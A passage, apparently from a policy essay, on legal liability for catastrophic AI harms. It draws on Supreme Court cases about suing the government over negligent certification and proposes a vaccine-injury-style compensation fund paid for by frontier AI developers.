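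Suing the government is harder still. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims that federal inspectors had negligently certified an airliner that later caught fire. It held that the decision to inspect only some features was a matter of policy. Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, it allowed a suit by the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine, because they alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data the law required. A statute that lists specific tests the agency must complete before approval would therefore give victims a claim if officials skipped one, but a general duty to consider safety probably would not.

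If an attack killed thousands of people, no developer or evaluator could pay all the damages. Congress faced a smaller version of this problem with childhood vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. It set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without making them prove negligence. A charge on frontier developers' revenue could pay for a similar fund, and courts could still make a careless developer reimburse the fund.
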